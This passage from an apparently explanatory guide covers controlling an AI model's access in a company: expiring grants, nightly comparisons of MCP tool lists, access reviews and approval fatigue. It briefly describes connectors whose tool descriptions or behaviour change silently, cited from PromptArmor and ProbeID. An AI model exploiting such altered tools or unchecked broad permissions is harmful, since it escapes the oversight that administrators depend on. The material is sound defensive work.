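Turning on the setting after an attack doesn't remove existing actions or consent. It is also unclear how the setting treats changes to existing actions, so an administrator shouldn't rely on it to catch the kinds of change behind PromptArmor's 664 altered inputs and 12 reclassified tools.

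Employees also widen an assistant's access by letting it run commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed this for certain commands, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

### Expiry dates, alerts and access reviews

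A company has three ways to keep permissions from growing back, which differ most in what happens when everybody is busy.

| Method | If nobody acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring grant | Access ends | Changes before the expiry date; careless renewals |
| Alert on change | The change stays in effect | Access that was too broad from the start; changes the alert can't detect |
| Periodic review | Depends on the review's settings | Whatever reviewers approve without reading |

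*Expiring grants* are the safest of these options when people forget to act. Klue's abandoned prototype credential would have stopped working automatically if it had had an expiry date. However, overlooking a renewal interrupts work, and people soon approve frequent renewals without thinking. Ostrey limits the assistant's access to each site to six months, which is long enough to cover the quarterly contract review, and whoever renews it has to name the task it serves.

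After the closure tests, Ostrey's administrator saves a list of the assistant's tools, with their descriptions, inputs, scopes and server addresses, and a script compares it with the current list every night. Watching version numbers alone isn't enough. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers and found seven tools whose behaviour had changed, although every server's recorded version was the same. For that reason, the administrator also repeats the marker test every month.

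PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to judge how likely it is to change again. Bharti's data partly support this. Of the servers that changed in the first half of the study, 31.2% changed again in the second half, compared with 4.4% of the others. But rechecking only the 5% that had changed most would have found about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, and none of the new ones. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its text changes, and also rechecking every entry regularly. Ostrey has few enough connectors left to do both easily.

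Many regulations require *access reviews*, in which managers periodically confirm or withdraw each permission, but these reviews have a poor record. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is unnecessary, and the average answer was 22.8%. The paper compares this with a case study of a real review, in which managers withdrew 1.2% of permissions. The first figure is an estimate and the second comes from a single company, so the true gap could be smaller, but a difference of almost twentyfold is hard to explain by chance.

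Managers reviewing permissions have reasons to approve them, since staff complain about wrong removals and earlier reviewers share the blame for wrong approvals. To test whether the review form could help, Baumer and colleagues asked 102 participants, mostly students, to review 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half were unnecessary, and a written description of the department's work made clear which. One group saw every permission already marked "accept", another saw them all marked "reject", and a third had to choose with nothing marked in advance.

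| Starting choice | Permissions approved | Share of approved permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 51.8% | 22.9% |

People who started from "reject" removed more permissions, including more that staff needed, and the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. The six people who finished within six minutes did so badly that, on the study's main accuracy measure, the department was worse off than before the review.

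Users show the same habit with approval prompts for single actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support an automated check that it was making the default, and approving a command in the middle of a task isn't the same as reviewing a list of permissions. But the drop in refusals over a session is a good reason to keep those lists short.

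ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* advises companies to track the share of permissions that each review removes, and to review less often if the share is low. Reviewing less often can backfire, because a low share may mean that the permissions are right or that nobody read them. Ostrey puts two invented grants that nobody should keep into each review. If a manager approves them, the administrator goes through that manager's list again in person.

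The company also has to decide what happens when a reviewer doesn't reply. *Zero Trust in Azure Identity* (2021) lists Microsoft's options: leave the access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow the system's recommendation, which may be to remove access from someone who hasn't signed in for 30 days. A recommendation based on sign-ins would miss an employee who signs in daily but never uses the permission. Ostrey removes the access if the reviewer doesn't reply after one reminder.

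Its first review has 11 lines. The 260 employees' approvals count as one line because they all have the same scopes. The other ten are the four sites, the index connection, the three ticket identities and the two invented grants. Both managers who take part reject the invented grants.

In the fourth month, the nightly comparison shows five new tools, one of which shares files by link. That tool is off because the administrator disabled new actions, and it couldn't work without a write scope. The sales team asks for it, but for every task anyone can think of, an employee could create the link in SharePoint, so the administrator leaves it off.
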